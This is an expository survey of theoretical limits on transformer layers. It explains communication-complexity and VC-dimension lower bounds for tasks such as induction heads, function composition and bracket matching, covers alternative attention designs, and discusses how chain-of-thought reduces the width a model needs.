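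A gentler version of the task asks for statistics instead of the last occurrence. In Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, the model looks at every earlier place where the last k symbols appeared and has to output how often each symbol came next. This is the natural way to predict a Markov process of order k, in which the next symbol depends only on the previous k. For k = 3 and an alphabet of three symbols, they prove that a single layer must satisfy

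$$2pH + Dp + 2 \;\ge\; \frac{N}{3}$$

where D is the length of each token's vector. The left side contains a sum instead of the product Hdp, probably because the layer merges the outputs of all its heads into one vector of D numbers, which Alice can send in place of H separate ones. In the usual design, D = Hd and the difference is slight. With 12 heads, D = 768 and p = 16, the bound takes hold at about 38,000 symbols. It applies only to layers whose frequencies are accurate to within 1/(3N), however, which at that length is less than one part in 100,000. A layer that was off by one percentage point would not contradict it.

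A transformer with two layers and k heads in the first can do the task for any k, since each head can look back a different number of places. Rajaraman and colleagues also construct a network with three layers and one head per layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) later showed that two layers can represent induction heads for Markov processes of any order.

### Which network fails depends on who holds what

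The induction-heads proof works because Alice and Bob may hold alternate symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues build a general method on this freedom to choose how the input is divided. A single attention layer yields a protocol for any division of the input, but the protocol may need messages in both directions. A recurrent network yields a protocol only when Alice holds the beginning of the sequence and Bob holds the rest, but then only Alice has to send messages. A task can therefore be hard for one architecture and easy for the other.

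One small attention layer can look up a symbol in a list by its position if the last token specifies that position. A recurrent network needs at least N bits of memory to do the same for a list of N symbols, because the position comes after the list. A memory of 128 numbers at 64 bits each is therefore too small for a list of more than 8,192 symbols.

Checking brackets has the opposite result. The task is to decide whether a string of round and square brackets balances and never nests more than two deep. A recurrent network of constant size can do this because it only has to store which brackets are open, and there are never more than two. If Alice holds the first half of the string, she can tell Bob everything he needs in a few bits.

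Now let Alice hold the symbols in odd places and Bob those in even places. Alice's half of a valid string determines Bob's half completely. In "(())" she holds "(" and ")", and the only symbols that complete them correctly are Bob's "(" and ")". In "([])" she holds "(" and "]", and he must have "[" and ")". If both strings led to the same exchange of messages, Alice and Bob would also accept a mixture of her half of the first and his half of the second, which is "([))". So every valid string needs an exchange of its own. There are $2^{N-1}$ valid strings of length N, and the protocol must use at least N − 1 bits. For a single layer, this gives

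$$Hd \;\ge\; \frac{N-1}{3(p + \log N)}$$

if d is the length of a head's output. The layer with 12 heads must get some string wrong once the length passes about 74,000 brackets, roughly where the induction-heads bound takes hold for single bits. Two layers are enough for this task as well. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which gives recipes for building transformers by hand, cites both bounds next to its own constructions for induction heads and brackets, which use several layers.

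Recurrent networks and one-layer transformers both need a size of order N to decide whether the two halves of a sequence are identical, or to solve set disjointness. A two-layer transformer can compare the halves with only two heads and vectors of order log N numbers. In the first layer, each token in the second half retrieves its counterpart from the first half and compares the two. The second layer averages the results to detect any mismatch. The bound for identical halves is weaker than the one for disjointness because it covers only networks that are always correct. If Alice and Bob may use randomness and accept a small risk of error, they can compare two long strings with on the order of log N bits, but disjointness still requires on the order of N bits.

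Bhattamishra and colleagues also consider a task closer to how people use language models. The prompt contains labeled examples, and the model must give a new example the label of the most similar earlier one. Two layers with vectors of order log N numbers can do this if the closest example is closer than the others by a clear margin. A recurrent network needs at least N/2 bits of memory. In a special case, associative recall, the earlier examples are all different and the new example is identical to one of them. They could not determine whether one small layer can do this. The alternating division in the induction-heads proof seems to show that one layer needs a width of order N here too. If Alice holds the labels and Bob the examples, Bob can put the example that matches the new one next to whichever label he wants and fill the other places with distinct examples.

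The table gives the width Hdp in bits, up to constant factors. For the tasks on sequences of length N, p is of order log N.

| Task | One layer | Two layers | Communication problem behind the one-layer lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match2 | log N is enough | Not needed | None |
| Match3 | At least N/log log N | Unknown; a power of N by conjecture | Set disjointness |
| Averaging q positions (one head) | At least q; q log N numbers are enough | Not needed | Set disjointness on q items |
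| Lookup by position, named in the last token | (log N)² is enough | Not needed | None |
| Induction heads | At least N | log N is enough | INDEX |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | At least N | A small network is enough | Bracket matching with alternate symbols |
| Identical halves | At least N | (log N)² is enough | Equality of two strings |
| Set disjointness | At least N | A power of log N is enough | Set disjointness |

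## What the proofs owe to limited precision and to the form of attention

The one-layer proofs from communication complexity rely on two properties of attention. Each number has only p bits, and each head's output is a ratio of sums that Faye and Grace can compute separately. If precision is unlimited, the bit-counting argument fails, although some of the limits still hold for another reason. A single small layer can compose functions if its attention doesn't split into separate sums this way.

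### How much a single number can hold

Suppose f maps the elements 1 to 5 to 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, and a head gives each of Faye's tokens a tenth of the weight of the token before it. Apart from a constant factor, her sum F is then 0.31415, which contains all of f. With enough digits, one head can carry the whole prompt to the last token this way, and a large enough per-token network can then compute the answer. This is consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, because H(d+1)p grows with the precision p. In the layer with 12 heads and d = 64, Faye sends 780 numbers. A random function on 20,000 elements contains 285,754 bits, so if each number had 367 bits, the theorem would no longer rule out this layer.

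Language models use much shorter numbers. Papers on the limits of attention often assume that p is a constant times log N, where log N is 20 bits for a million tokens. *Poly-Attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) uses a p of order log n to construct networks, but its lower bounds only require p to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Models commonly store numbers in 16 bits and sometimes in 8, though the hardware often adds them up in 32. For the layer with 12 heads, the theorem on function composition begins to apply at about n = 665 with 8 bits, 1,220 with 16 and 2,240 with 32.

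Limited precision is therefore a realistic assumption for the lower bounds. It is more of a problem for the constructions, which often store a token's position, or even its square, in a single number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, consecutive whole numbers can be represented exactly only up to 256. A real network would have to split a longer number across several coordinates.

### Limits that survive unlimited precision

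Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, gave the first lower bounds for a softmax layer that hold for any precision p. He limits the size of the per-token network instead of the precision, since an unlimited network could decode the whole prompt from a single number. His proof uses the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory, instead of counting bits.

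A collection of yes/no questions shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the $2^m$ possible patterns of answers, some question in the collection produces that pattern. The VC dimension of the collection is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the questions "is x greater than c?", where c is any real number, shatter one input but not two, because no c gives a "yes" for the smaller number and a "no" for the larger. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though c can have infinitely many digits.

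A number may hold unlimited information that a short calculation cannot extract. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved a general version of this in 1995. If a question has few numerical parameters, and answering it takes few additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons, the VC dimension is small. The exponentials in softmax are not among these operations, but each party computes its own before the parties combine their sums, so the result still applies.

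In Kozachinskiy's version of function composition, the prompt lists one function φ on n elements, and the layer must decide whether φ(φ(1)) = 1. He lets φ(1) be any element a from 2 to n and makes every other entry either 1 or 2, so the answer is "yes" exactly when entry a is 1. One party holds a and the other holds the remaining entries, and the head's output is again a ratio of their sums. Kozachinskiy treats the first party's sums as the input to a yes-or-no function and the second party's sums as its parameters. By choosing the other entries, the second party can produce any pattern of answers for the n − 1 possible values of a. With n = 4, for example, the entries 1, 2, 1 give "yes" for a = 2, "no" for a = 3 and "yes" for a = 4. A correct layer would therefore have a VC dimension of at least n − 1, which requires d or the size of the per-token network to be at least some fixed power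 of n.

The answer has to appear at one fixed token whose initial vector contains nothing from the input. This token resembles the question mark at the end of the birthplace prompt, but here the question never changes. A head can easily find φ(1) because it is always in the same place, so the difficulty lies in the second lookup. Kozachinskiy and colleagues later proved the same kind of limit for a prompt that ends with x, by fixing x = 1.

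In Kozachinskiy's other task, the pair search behind the Match3 proof, the layer must decide at a separate token whether any two numbers in a list add up to zero. His method works because the task contains set disjointness, whose VC dimension is n for sets drawn from n items.

For palindromes, the limit depends on precision. A small layer with few bits per number cannot check whether a string of 0s and 1s reads the same in both directions, but with unlimited precision it can. It subtracts the last symbol from the first, the second-to-last from the second and so on, then adds up the differences with weights 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on. For 1101, the differences are 0 and 1, so the total is 0.1. Later differences are too small to cancel an earlier one, so the total is zero only for a palindrome. For a string of N symbols, this takes on the order of N bits of precision. The underlying communication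 problem is to decide whether two strings are equal. Its VC dimension is only 1, because the question "is your string the same as mine?" gets a "yes" for only one string.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues extend the method to layers with many heads. They define the split-VC dimension of a task as the highest VC dimension that any division of the input between two parties can produce. At least one of H, d and the size of the per-token network must be at least some fixed power of this dimension. They apply the bound to function composition, Match3 and a new task, the composition of two relations. The input to the new task is two √N × √N tables, and the layer must decide for every pair i and j whether some third element is related to i in the first table and to j in the second. If both tables record who has written papers together, the question is whether two researchers have a common co-author.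 Even a single entry of the answer includes set disjointness on √N − 1 items as a special case. Two ordinary layers can compose functions, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no apparent way to compose relations with any constant number of layers.

These theorems don't specify the prompt length at which the limit takes effect, but that length is probably enormous. Goldberg and Jerrum's upper bound on the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters times the number of arithmetic steps. The layer with 12 heads has 780 parameters in this sense, and its per-token network would typically have 4.7 million weights. The product is over three billion, so the argument would rule out this layer only for lists with billions of entries, far more than bit counting requires.

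### Heads that score three tokens at once

An ordinary head scores pairs of positions. A third-order head scores triples, so position i attends to pairs of positions j and l. James Clift and colleagues proposed such a mechanism in 2020, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed that it can solve Match3. Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues introduced, scores triples in a cheaper way. If $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_l$ are the vectors that the head computes for the three positions, the scores are

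$$\text{third-order: } \sum_{r=1}^{d} a_{i,r}\, b_{j,r}\, c_{l,r} \qquad\qquad \text{Strassen: } a_i \cdot b_j + b_j \cdot c_l + c_l \cdot a_i$$

In both designs, softmax turns the scores for all pairs (j, l) into weights. For each pair, the model multiplies a value vector from position j by one from position l, coordinate by coordinate, and the output is the weighted average of these products.

To see how a Strassen head composes two functions, let the first n tokens list g and the next n list f, and let the last token contain x. Kozachinskiy and colleagues choose the vectors so that the score at the last token is a large negative multiple of

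$$(x - j)^2 + \big(g(j) - (l - n)\big)^2$$

Dot products can produce such squares, since $(x-j)^2$ is the dot product of $(x^2, -2x, 1)$ and $(1, j, j^2)$. If x = 3 and g(3) = 7, both squares are zero only when j = 3 and l = n + 7. The second token in this pair contains f(7). The head puts almost all of its weight on the pair and outputs the right answer.

The second square compares one of Grace's tokens with one of Faye's, so neither Grace nor Faye can compute it alone. The sums therefore no longer split into a part for each person, and the impossibility proof fails. One layer of Strassen attention with a constant number of heads and a constant d can also compose relations and solve Match3.

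The communication proof can still apply to a head that scores triples if its sums split between the two parties. In triangular attention, an earlier design for inputs that form a table, entry (i, j) combines entries (i, l) and (l, j) for every l. One such head can compose relations, so Kozachinskiy and colleagues use a different task, which asks whether two researchers have different co-authors from the same university. They place the first researcher's co-authors and the second's in separate halves of the list, so that each l involves only one party's data. The proof then applies to triangular attention, although a Strassen head can do the task.

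Third-order attention and Strassen attention are slower than ordinary attention. Ordinary attention on N tokens takes on the order of N² steps, and third-order attention takes N³. Strassen attention reduces to multiplying N × N matrices, which the best known algorithm does in about $N^{2.37}$ steps. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that this algorithm is highly theoretical, and that practical ones take about $N^{2.81}$ or N³. For 100,000 tokens, ignoring constants, $N^{2.81}$ is about 11,000 times N².

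### Chains of lookups inside one head

The composition above never uses the third term of the Strassen score, $c_l \cdot a_i$. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that leaving it out brings the running time back to order N². Their general scheme, poly-attention, describes a head by a polynomial whose terms specify which positions to score together. Ordinary attention is $x_1x_2$, third-order attention is $x_1x_2x_3$ and Strassen attention is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1$. One head with the polynomial

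$$x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_t x_{t+1}$$

can compose t functions, for any fixed t.

The time saving comes from doing the sums in the right order. For t = 2, with v and w as the value vectors, the numerator of the head's output at position i is

$$\sum_{j} e^{a_i \cdot b_j}\; v_j \odot \Big(\sum_{l} e^{b_j \cdot c_l}\, w_l\Big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The inner sum doesn't depend on i, so the layer computes it once for each j. In effect, it looks up f(g(j)) for every j on Grace's list, and the outer sum then picks the entry for j = x. The third Strassen term would tie l back to i and prevent this. More generally, a head runs in about N² steps if its polynomial, drawn as a graph with an edge for each term, contains no loop and has no term with more than two variables. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that all other polynomials take longer unless standard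 conjectures in complexity theory are false or the entries of the vectors are very small.

They also timed small models with random weights on 100 tokens, using an NVIDIA A100 processor.

| Attention | Functions a small model can compose | Steps for N tokens | Time at 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | One lookup only | N² | 1.08 ms |
| Ordinary, two layers | 2 | N² | 1.78 ms |
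| Third-order, one layer | 2 | N³ | 13.81 ms |
| Strassen, one layer | 2 | $N^{2.37}$ in theory | 3.40 ms |
| Chain with t = 2, one layer | 2 | N² | 1.37 ms |

### Where the limit returns

According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, third-order and Strassen attention need nearly n heads to compose three functions if d is of order log n and p is small. They derive this from a communication problem called myopic pointer jumping, which has t functions and t players. Everyone knows x, and player i knows every function except $f_i$ and those after $f_{i+1}$. The players send messages to a coordinator, who must name the element reached by applying the functions to x in turn.

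With two players, this is the game from the proof about ordinary attention, with Faye as Player 1 and Grace as Player 2. With three, Player 3 knows $f_1$ and $f_2$ and can tell the coordinator where the first two lookups lead. Only Player 2 knows $f_3$, but he doesn't know $f_2$, so this is again INDEX. In *Lower Bounds for Multi-Player Pointer Jumping* (2006), Amit Chakrabarti studied a harder case in which the players speak in turn and hear the earlier messages. The poly-attention paper takes a lower bound of order n/t bits from his work. Brody later proved that in a deterministic protocol, some player must send n/2 bits however many players there are.

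The step from this game to attention appears to have a gap. The output of a Strassen head includes contributions from pairs with one token from the list for $f_2$ and one from the list for $f_3$, and no player in the myopic game knows both functions. Letting each player know every function except one would repair this, because any pair of tokens leaves out at least one of the three functions, so some player could compute that pair's contribution. But the players would no longer be myopic, and the known bounds for that game are weaker. Wigderson's lower bound for three players, reported in *One-way multi-party communication lower bound for pointer jumping with applications*, is of order √n. *Sublinear Communication Protocols for Multi-Party Pointer Jumping and a Related Lower Bound* (Brody and Chakrabarti, 2008) gives protocols that use fewer bits than any fixed fraction of n. The claim about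 nearly n heads may well be true, but the repaired argument would establish only about √n.

The same argument, with the same gap, limits a chain head built for t functions when the prompt requires t + 1. Peng and colleagues blame the original weakness on softmax, which computes a token's next vector with "very scant non-local information". They challenge others to find an attention layer immune to their argument. For function composition, the new designs mostly move the limit to longer chains. A chain head takes on the order of tN² steps, as many as t ordinary attention operations, because it performs t lookups in succession within what counts as one layer. Stacking ordinary layers also adds lookups, and in both cases the designer has to fix their number in advance.

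Strassen attention offers more than this for Match3 and for relations, where nobody has shown that a few extra ordinary layers would be enough. To detect three numbers that add up to zero, the head uses the square of their sum as its score. That square contains all three pairwise products, which link the numbers in a loop. A chain of products excludes such loops so that it can be computed quickly.

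## Proofs for transformers with several layers

The one-layer proof fails at the second layer because Faye can no longer compute her sums alone. She and Grace would first have to exchange partial sums for each of their tokens. In the layer with 12 heads, this takes 12,480 bits per token, while a fact about one of 1,220 elements contains only about ten bits. Faye would need far fewer bits to send her whole list, and a protocol that allows her to do so can't lead to a contradiction.

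Bhattamishra and colleagues show that for every way of dividing N input bits equally between two parties, there is a two-layer transformer, with vectors of only order log N numbers, whose output Alice and Bob can't compute without exchanging at least N/2 bits. No equal division therefore allows a low-communication conversion for all transformers. Researchers first got around this by relying on conjectures about circuits and parallel computers. They later found a proof that needs no conjectures but works only for decoders.

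### Encoders and open problems about circuits

One way to prove conditional limits on transformers uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. (A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough.) *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) reports that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a constant number of layers and precision of order log N. Peng and colleagues placed transformers in logarithmic space, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a working memory of order log N bits. Each result limits transformers only if some task lies outside the corresponding class. For example, complexity theorists conjecture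 that evaluating long logical formulas lies outside TC0. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate formulas of every length. Unlike the communication bounds, these limits apply even when the model's width exceeds the length of the prompt.

One might hope to replace the conjectures with a proof. For encoders, this would be very hard. Michael Hahn suggested in a footnote in 2020 that an unconditional bound on encoders would imply a breakthrough on circuits, and Chen and colleagues supply the argument. They consider circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. An encoder with 6L layers can simulate any such circuit of depth L:

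- A gate with few wires gets one position in the encoder, which fetches each of the gate's inputs with a separate head.
- A gate with many wires gets several positions. Each adds up a share of the inputs, and another head then combines the shares.
- The remaining layers look up the gate's output for that total.

If the circuit has N inputs and s wires, the encoder needs a width of about (s/N)². A proof that 18-layer encoders need a width of at least $N^{\varepsilon}$ for some task, where ε is any positive constant, would therefore imply that symmetric circuits of depth 3 need about $N^{1+\varepsilon/2}$ wires for the same task. Chen and colleagues report that complexity theorists had no non-trivial lower bound for such circuits, even those with only a constant multiple of N wires.

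Their simulation lets the weights differ between positions. If every position must use the same weights, a bound follows from a standard theorem about running time. Chen and colleagues consider that bound uninteresting because it only shows that a small set of weights can't store enough information.

The simulation also needs positions to read inputs from anywhere in the sequence. In a decoder, positions cannot attend to later ones, and the unconditional proof depends on this restriction.

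### Layers as rounds of parallel computation

In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compare transformer layers with rounds of massively parallel computation, a standard model of how data centres process large inputs. In this model, many machines split an input of N words. Each has a memory of order $N^{\delta}$ words, with δ below 1, so none can hold the whole input. In each round, a machine performs any computation on the contents of its memory, then sends and receives at most as many words as its memory can hold. The model measures an algorithm's efficiency only by the number of rounds.

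A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate any protocol with R rounds. The per-token networks perform each machine's local computation, and attention delivers the messages. A machine may receive several messages at once, but an attention head can only return their average. To make the messages recoverable, Sanford and colleagues reuse the construction for averaging over a few chosen positions and write each message into several places in the vector. The vectors need on the order of $N^{4\delta} \log N$ numbers, so the result is useful only for δ below 1/4, because with more memory per machine they would be long enough to hold the whole prompt. A follow-up paper by Sanford and others removed this restriction.

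In the other direction, machines can simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, provided that the vector length times the number of heads is at most N raised to some power below 1. The simulation uses about N² machines because each pair of tokens needs its own machine to compute their score. Depth and rounds therefore match up to a constant factor, so algorithms and limits carry over between transformers and these machines. For instance, a transformer can find the connected components of a graph with depth proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two connected nodes.

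Whether this depth is necessary depends on a conjecture. Suppose a graph is either one cycle of N nodes or two cycles of N/2 nodes each. One could find out which by walking N/2 steps around a cycle from any node, because this leads back to the start only if there are two cycles. The "one-versus-two cycle" conjecture is that no parallel protocol with limited memory per machine can distinguish the two cases in fewer than order log N rounds. If it is true, depth of order log D is necessary when D is at least some fixed power of N and the width is somewhat smaller than D.

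Sanford and colleagues apply the same argument to k-hop reasoning, in the form of repeated induction heads. In the sequence "b d a b c a", the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer after one hop is "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "d", so the answer after two hops is "d".

Although k hops seem to require k layers, a decoder with one head per layer and vectors of constant length needs only

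$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. Sixteen hops take 6 layers and a thousand take 11. The saving comes from letting every token look up its own next hop in parallel. Once each token has a pointer to the place one hop away, it can copy the pointer it finds there, which gives it a pointer to the place two hops away. The next layer gives four hops, then eight. All the pointers lead backwards, so this works in a decoder.

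If the cycle conjecture holds, a depth of order log k is also necessary when k grows as a fixed power of N, no faster than $\sqrt{N}$, and the width stays somewhat below k. The lower bound doesn't specify the constant factor, so it doesn't rule out doing sixteen hops in five layers. However, small models that Sanford and colleagues trained needed about as many layers as the formula gives.

### A chain that a decoder can't shorten

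The doubling trick works because each token already has everything it needs to find its next hop. Chen and colleagues designed a task in which it doesn't. The prompt lists L functions in reverse order, from $f_L$ down to $f_1$, followed by a starting element x and a final token that contains L − 1 further values, $w_1, \dots, w_{L-1}$. The model must compute

$$i_1 = f_1(x), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1})$$

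and output $i_L$. For L = 2, suppose that $f_1$ gives the city where each person lives and $f_2$ gives the mayor of each city in each year. The prompt lists the mayors, then the people's cities, and ends with "Anna" and "1990". The answer is the person who was mayor of Anna's city in 1990.

The token for the fact that Anna lives in Ghent comes after the list of mayors, so it can attend to that list. But it comes before the question, so it has no access to the year. Its vector could store the mayors of Ghent for every year, but with enough years they won't fit. The final token has access to the year, but it has to retrieve who the question is about and where she lives before it can look up the mayor.

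A decoder with L + 1 layers and one head per layer can do the task without any shortcut. The first layer fetches x, and each later layer does one lookup. Chen and colleagues prove that a small decoder with L layers can't do it.

### Players who forget

The proof uses a new model, the autoregressive communication model, in which each part of the prompt belongs to a different player. For L = 2, Faye holds $f_2$, Grace holds $f_1$, Xavier holds x, and Wanda holds w and must give the answer. Each layer of the decoder corresponds to one epoch of communication. In an epoch, each player may send everything they know to all the players whose parts come earlier in the prompt, and these bits are not counted. Each earlier player replies with at most 2Hdp bits for every token the sender holds, which is enough for the usual partial sums.

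The earlier players then forget what they were asked. This matches a decoder, where a later token never changes the vector of an earlier one. Faye can use Wanda's question to choose her reply, but in the next epoch she again knows only her own list. Grace remembers what Faye told her, but nothing she heard from Xavier or Wanda.

With one layer, the task is the birthplace question from the proof about function composition. Faye has a single function f on n elements, Xavier has x, and Wanda's token is empty, like the question mark at the end of the prompt. Wanda has to ask Faye before hearing x from Xavier, so the pigeonhole argument applies again. Faye gives the same reply for every function in some set R of at least $n^n / 2^{2Hdp}$ functions. Wanda can't tell these functions apart, so if she is always right, R can contain only one, and 2Hdp must be at least n log n.

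For more layers, Chen and colleagues replace R with an "indistinguishable decomposition", which consists of a set R of possible inputs for the players at the front of the prompt and a set Z for the players at the back. After a certain number of epochs, for any choice from Z, the back players have received the same messages whichever member of R the front players hold. R must stay large, meaning that the front players have revealed little, and Z must be varied enough to allow many different intermediate results.

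With two layers, the proof deals first with Grace and then with Faye. In the first epoch, Wanda knows the year but not the person, so Grace's reply to her can't depend on x. The proof takes the most common combination of replies, one for each of the W possible years, and keeps b of the functions for which Grace would give these replies. It also keeps a of the possible values of x. Chen and colleagues show that one can choose the b functions so that together they send the a people to at least ab/64 different cities. After the first epoch, Wanda can't tell which of the b functions Grace has.

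In the second epoch, Wanda knows the person and the year when she questions Faye. Her question is the same for all b of Grace's functions, and so is Faye's reply. Fixing one reply for every combination of person and year therefore takes on the order of Hdp × aW bits, without a factor of b. Chen and colleagues must also fix what Faye tells Grace and Xavier, and they choose the lengths of the lists so that all the replies total at most 16Hdp × aW bits. As before, choosing the most common replies leaves a large set R of functions for Faye that Wanda cannot tell apart at the end.

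If Wanda is always right, all the functions in R must agree on every mayor she might have to name. There are W years and at least ab/64 cities, so they must agree on at least abW/64 entries of Faye's list, each containing at least one bit. But Faye's replies fixed only 16Hdp × aW bits. When b is more than 1,024 times Hdp, R is too large for all its functions to agree on so many entries, so Wanda must sometimes be wrong.

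With more layers, the proof repeats this step. At each stage, it chooses a set of functions for the next player that the players behind can't yet tell apart, so the following epoch's questions don't depend on which one that player holds. Before each new stage, the proof must find a part of R in which every chosen function can be combined with every remaining input of the players further forward. This shrinks R considerably, so the lists must grow very steeply in length to compensate. Even for two layers, the proof gives $f_1$ a domain of $K^{10}$ elements and $f_2$ a domain of $K^{14}$, with K = (16Hdp)⁸.

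### How long the prompt has to be

The theorem is that an L-layer decoder fails on the task with L functions whenever

$$Hdp \;\le\; N^{2^{-4L}}$$

as long as L is at most about log log N. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. The table gives the prompt length at which the theorem rules out a width of 1,000 bits, which is very small compared with the 65,536 bits of the layer with 32 heads. The last column uses the explicit list lengths from the proof, which are shorter than the stated exponent implies for two or more layers. (For one layer, the constant factors make them slightly longer.)

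| Layers | Tokens, from the stated exponent | Tokens, from the list lengths in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^48 | About 10^52 |
| 2 | 10^768 | About 10^471 |
| 3 | 10^12,288 | About 10^4,848 |

For a prompt of a million tokens, the theorem rules out only two-layer decoders with a width of at most 1.06 bits, so it excludes no real model.

The true threshold may be much lower. For one layer it certainly is, because the theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out a width of about 1,000 bits once the function has 140 elements. For two layers, suppose the prompt lists the mayors of a thousand cities over a thousand years, and each mayor is one of a million people. Listing one city's mayors over all the years takes about 20,000 bits, and so does listing every city's mayor in one year. With a width of 1,000, Faye can send only 2,000 bits for each querying token. The two obvious shortcuts, in which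 Grace's tokens collect all the years or Wanda collects all the cities, therefore fail with about a million facts. Cleverer methods might still work, and the lengths in the table are much greater because the proof has to rule out every possible method.

Chen and colleagues say their theorem gives a theoretical justification for failures that Dziri and colleagues found in 2023, when language models' accuracy at multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles fell rapidly as the tasks needed more steps. But those prompts were far shorter than the lengths in the table, so the theorem can't explain these failures. It also gives no error rate, unlike the one-layer theorem of Peng and colleagues, because a decoder counts as failing if it gets a single prompt wrong.

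The theorem establishes that depth matters, without relying on any conjecture. For every fixed L, the width of an L-layer decoder must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of N, whereas L + 1 layers need only a width of some power of log N. Even a width of (log N)^100, which would be enormous at any practical length, is eventually too small for L layers as N grows. Before this proof, it remained possible that two layers of modest width could perform any fixed number of lookups.

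It also separates decoders from encoders. In an encoder, the first layer can copy the values $w_1, \dots, w_{L-1}$ to every token in the prompt. Each token then has the information needed for its next lookup, so doubling works again and an encoder needs at most $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers. For eight functions this is seven layers, while a small decoder needs nine. The formula gives no saving for two or four functions. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier separation between encoders and decoders relied on a conjecture about counting triples.

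The advantage of encoders here depends on the order of the prompt. If the final token came first, every later token in a decoder could attend to it in the first layer. The same doubling would then work, because each function's list comes after the list it depends on. The theorem therefore concerns prompts that put the question after the facts. A single layer can also do the task if it can write out a chain of thought.

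### Cheaper layers and quantum circuits

Several recent language models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention layers, which avoid the N² steps of ordinary attention. A linear attention head computes its weights in a way that lets it keep running totals instead of rereading earlier tokens. For a head of dimension d, these totals are d² + d numbers however long the prompt is, so the layer is in effect a recurrent network.

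Recurrent networks can't use the doubling trick. Sanford and colleagues prove, without assuming any conjecture, that to follow k hops a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or vectors with on the order of N/k⁶ numbers. The vector size in the second option falls quickly as k grows. With a million tokens and ten hops, N/k⁶ is 1.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, extend the proof of Chen and colleagues to models that mix the two kinds of layer. They add further rounds to each epoch, in which a message passes along the line of players from the front of the prompt to the back. The length of this message doesn't depend on the length of anyone's list. They prove that a model with L − 1 ordinary attention layers, each followed by $2^{3L^2}$ linear ones, can't compose L functions if

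$$Hdp \;\le\; N^{2^{-4L-2}}$$

For L = 2, one ordinary layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails, although three ordinary layers are enough. The comparison with extra layers is a useful theoretical result, but its exponent is weaker than in the original theorem. With L = 2 and a width of 1,000 bits, the prompt must have 10^3,072 tokens for the result to apply. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and say that its consequences for real models need practical tests.

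They also consider sparse attention, which saves time by compressing each block of B tokens into one vector and reading only a few selected blocks in full. A single-layer model of this kind needs a width of at least order B log N for a version of Match2 in which a number's match must come earlier in the list. An ordinary head needs only d = 3 for this task. The bound is restrictive at realistic sizes because it grows in proportion to block length.

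*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of Chen and colleagues, which it calls "iterated index", to compare decoders with quantum circuits of very small depth. These quantum circuits need many copies of each input. In an ordinary circuit, one input can feed any number of gates, but a quantum circuit needs extra depth to make copies. The paper therefore defines a version of the task whose prompt already contains the copies. The answer is the same as for iterated index if all the copies agree, and 0 otherwise.

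A quantum circuit with a depth of order log log N, followed by a single classical AND gate, can do this task. A decoder with L layers needs a width of at least some fixed power of N, because a small decoder that solved the version with copies could be turned into a protocol for the original. This bound is weaker than Chen and colleagues' bound, partly because the copies lengthen the prompt.

As in the original proof, the list lengths depend on L, so each depth has its own version of the problem. The result therefore doesn't show a single task on which quantum circuits have an advantage over decoders of every depth. For iterated index without the copies, a small decoder can succeed with one more layer.

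## Proofs of how many chain-of-thought steps are needed

Suppose a prompt lists the birthplaces of many people and the countries of many cities, and ends with the question of which country Alan Turing was born in. A single attention layer fails on this once the lists are long enough, but it can answer correctly if the model first writes "London". The query at "Turing" retrieves "London", which becomes the next token, and the query at "London" then retrieves "the UK". This splits the composition into two lookups, each of which a small head can do. In the game between Faye, Grace and Xavier, all three learn g(x) after the first step, so Faye only has to send one entry of f.

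Peng and colleagues suggest giving the model a sentence with gaps to fill, beginning "Turing was born in". A single layer could not fill the first gap from a long list, because the token before the gap is "in", which, like the question mark at the end of the birthplace prompt, contains no information about Turing. A one-layer model needs a chain of only names, each directly after the one before, while a two-layer model can use ordinary sentences.

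### Written tokens in place of layers

Chen and colleagues proved that CoT reduces the width needed to evaluate a chain of L functions, the task that small decoders with L layers cannot do. An example of such a chain is finding who was mayor of Anna's city in 1990. A single layer can do the task with L CoT steps and a width of some power of log N, whereas L layers without CoT need a width of at least a fixed power of N.

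In the mayor example, L is 2 and the prompt ends with "Anna" and "1990". The first pass, at the last token, fetches "Anna" from its fixed position and writes a single token for Anna and 1990 together. The second pass finds Anna's city, Ghent, and writes a token for Ghent and 1990. The third finds the mayor. Each token has to repeat the year because a single layer builds its query from that token alone.

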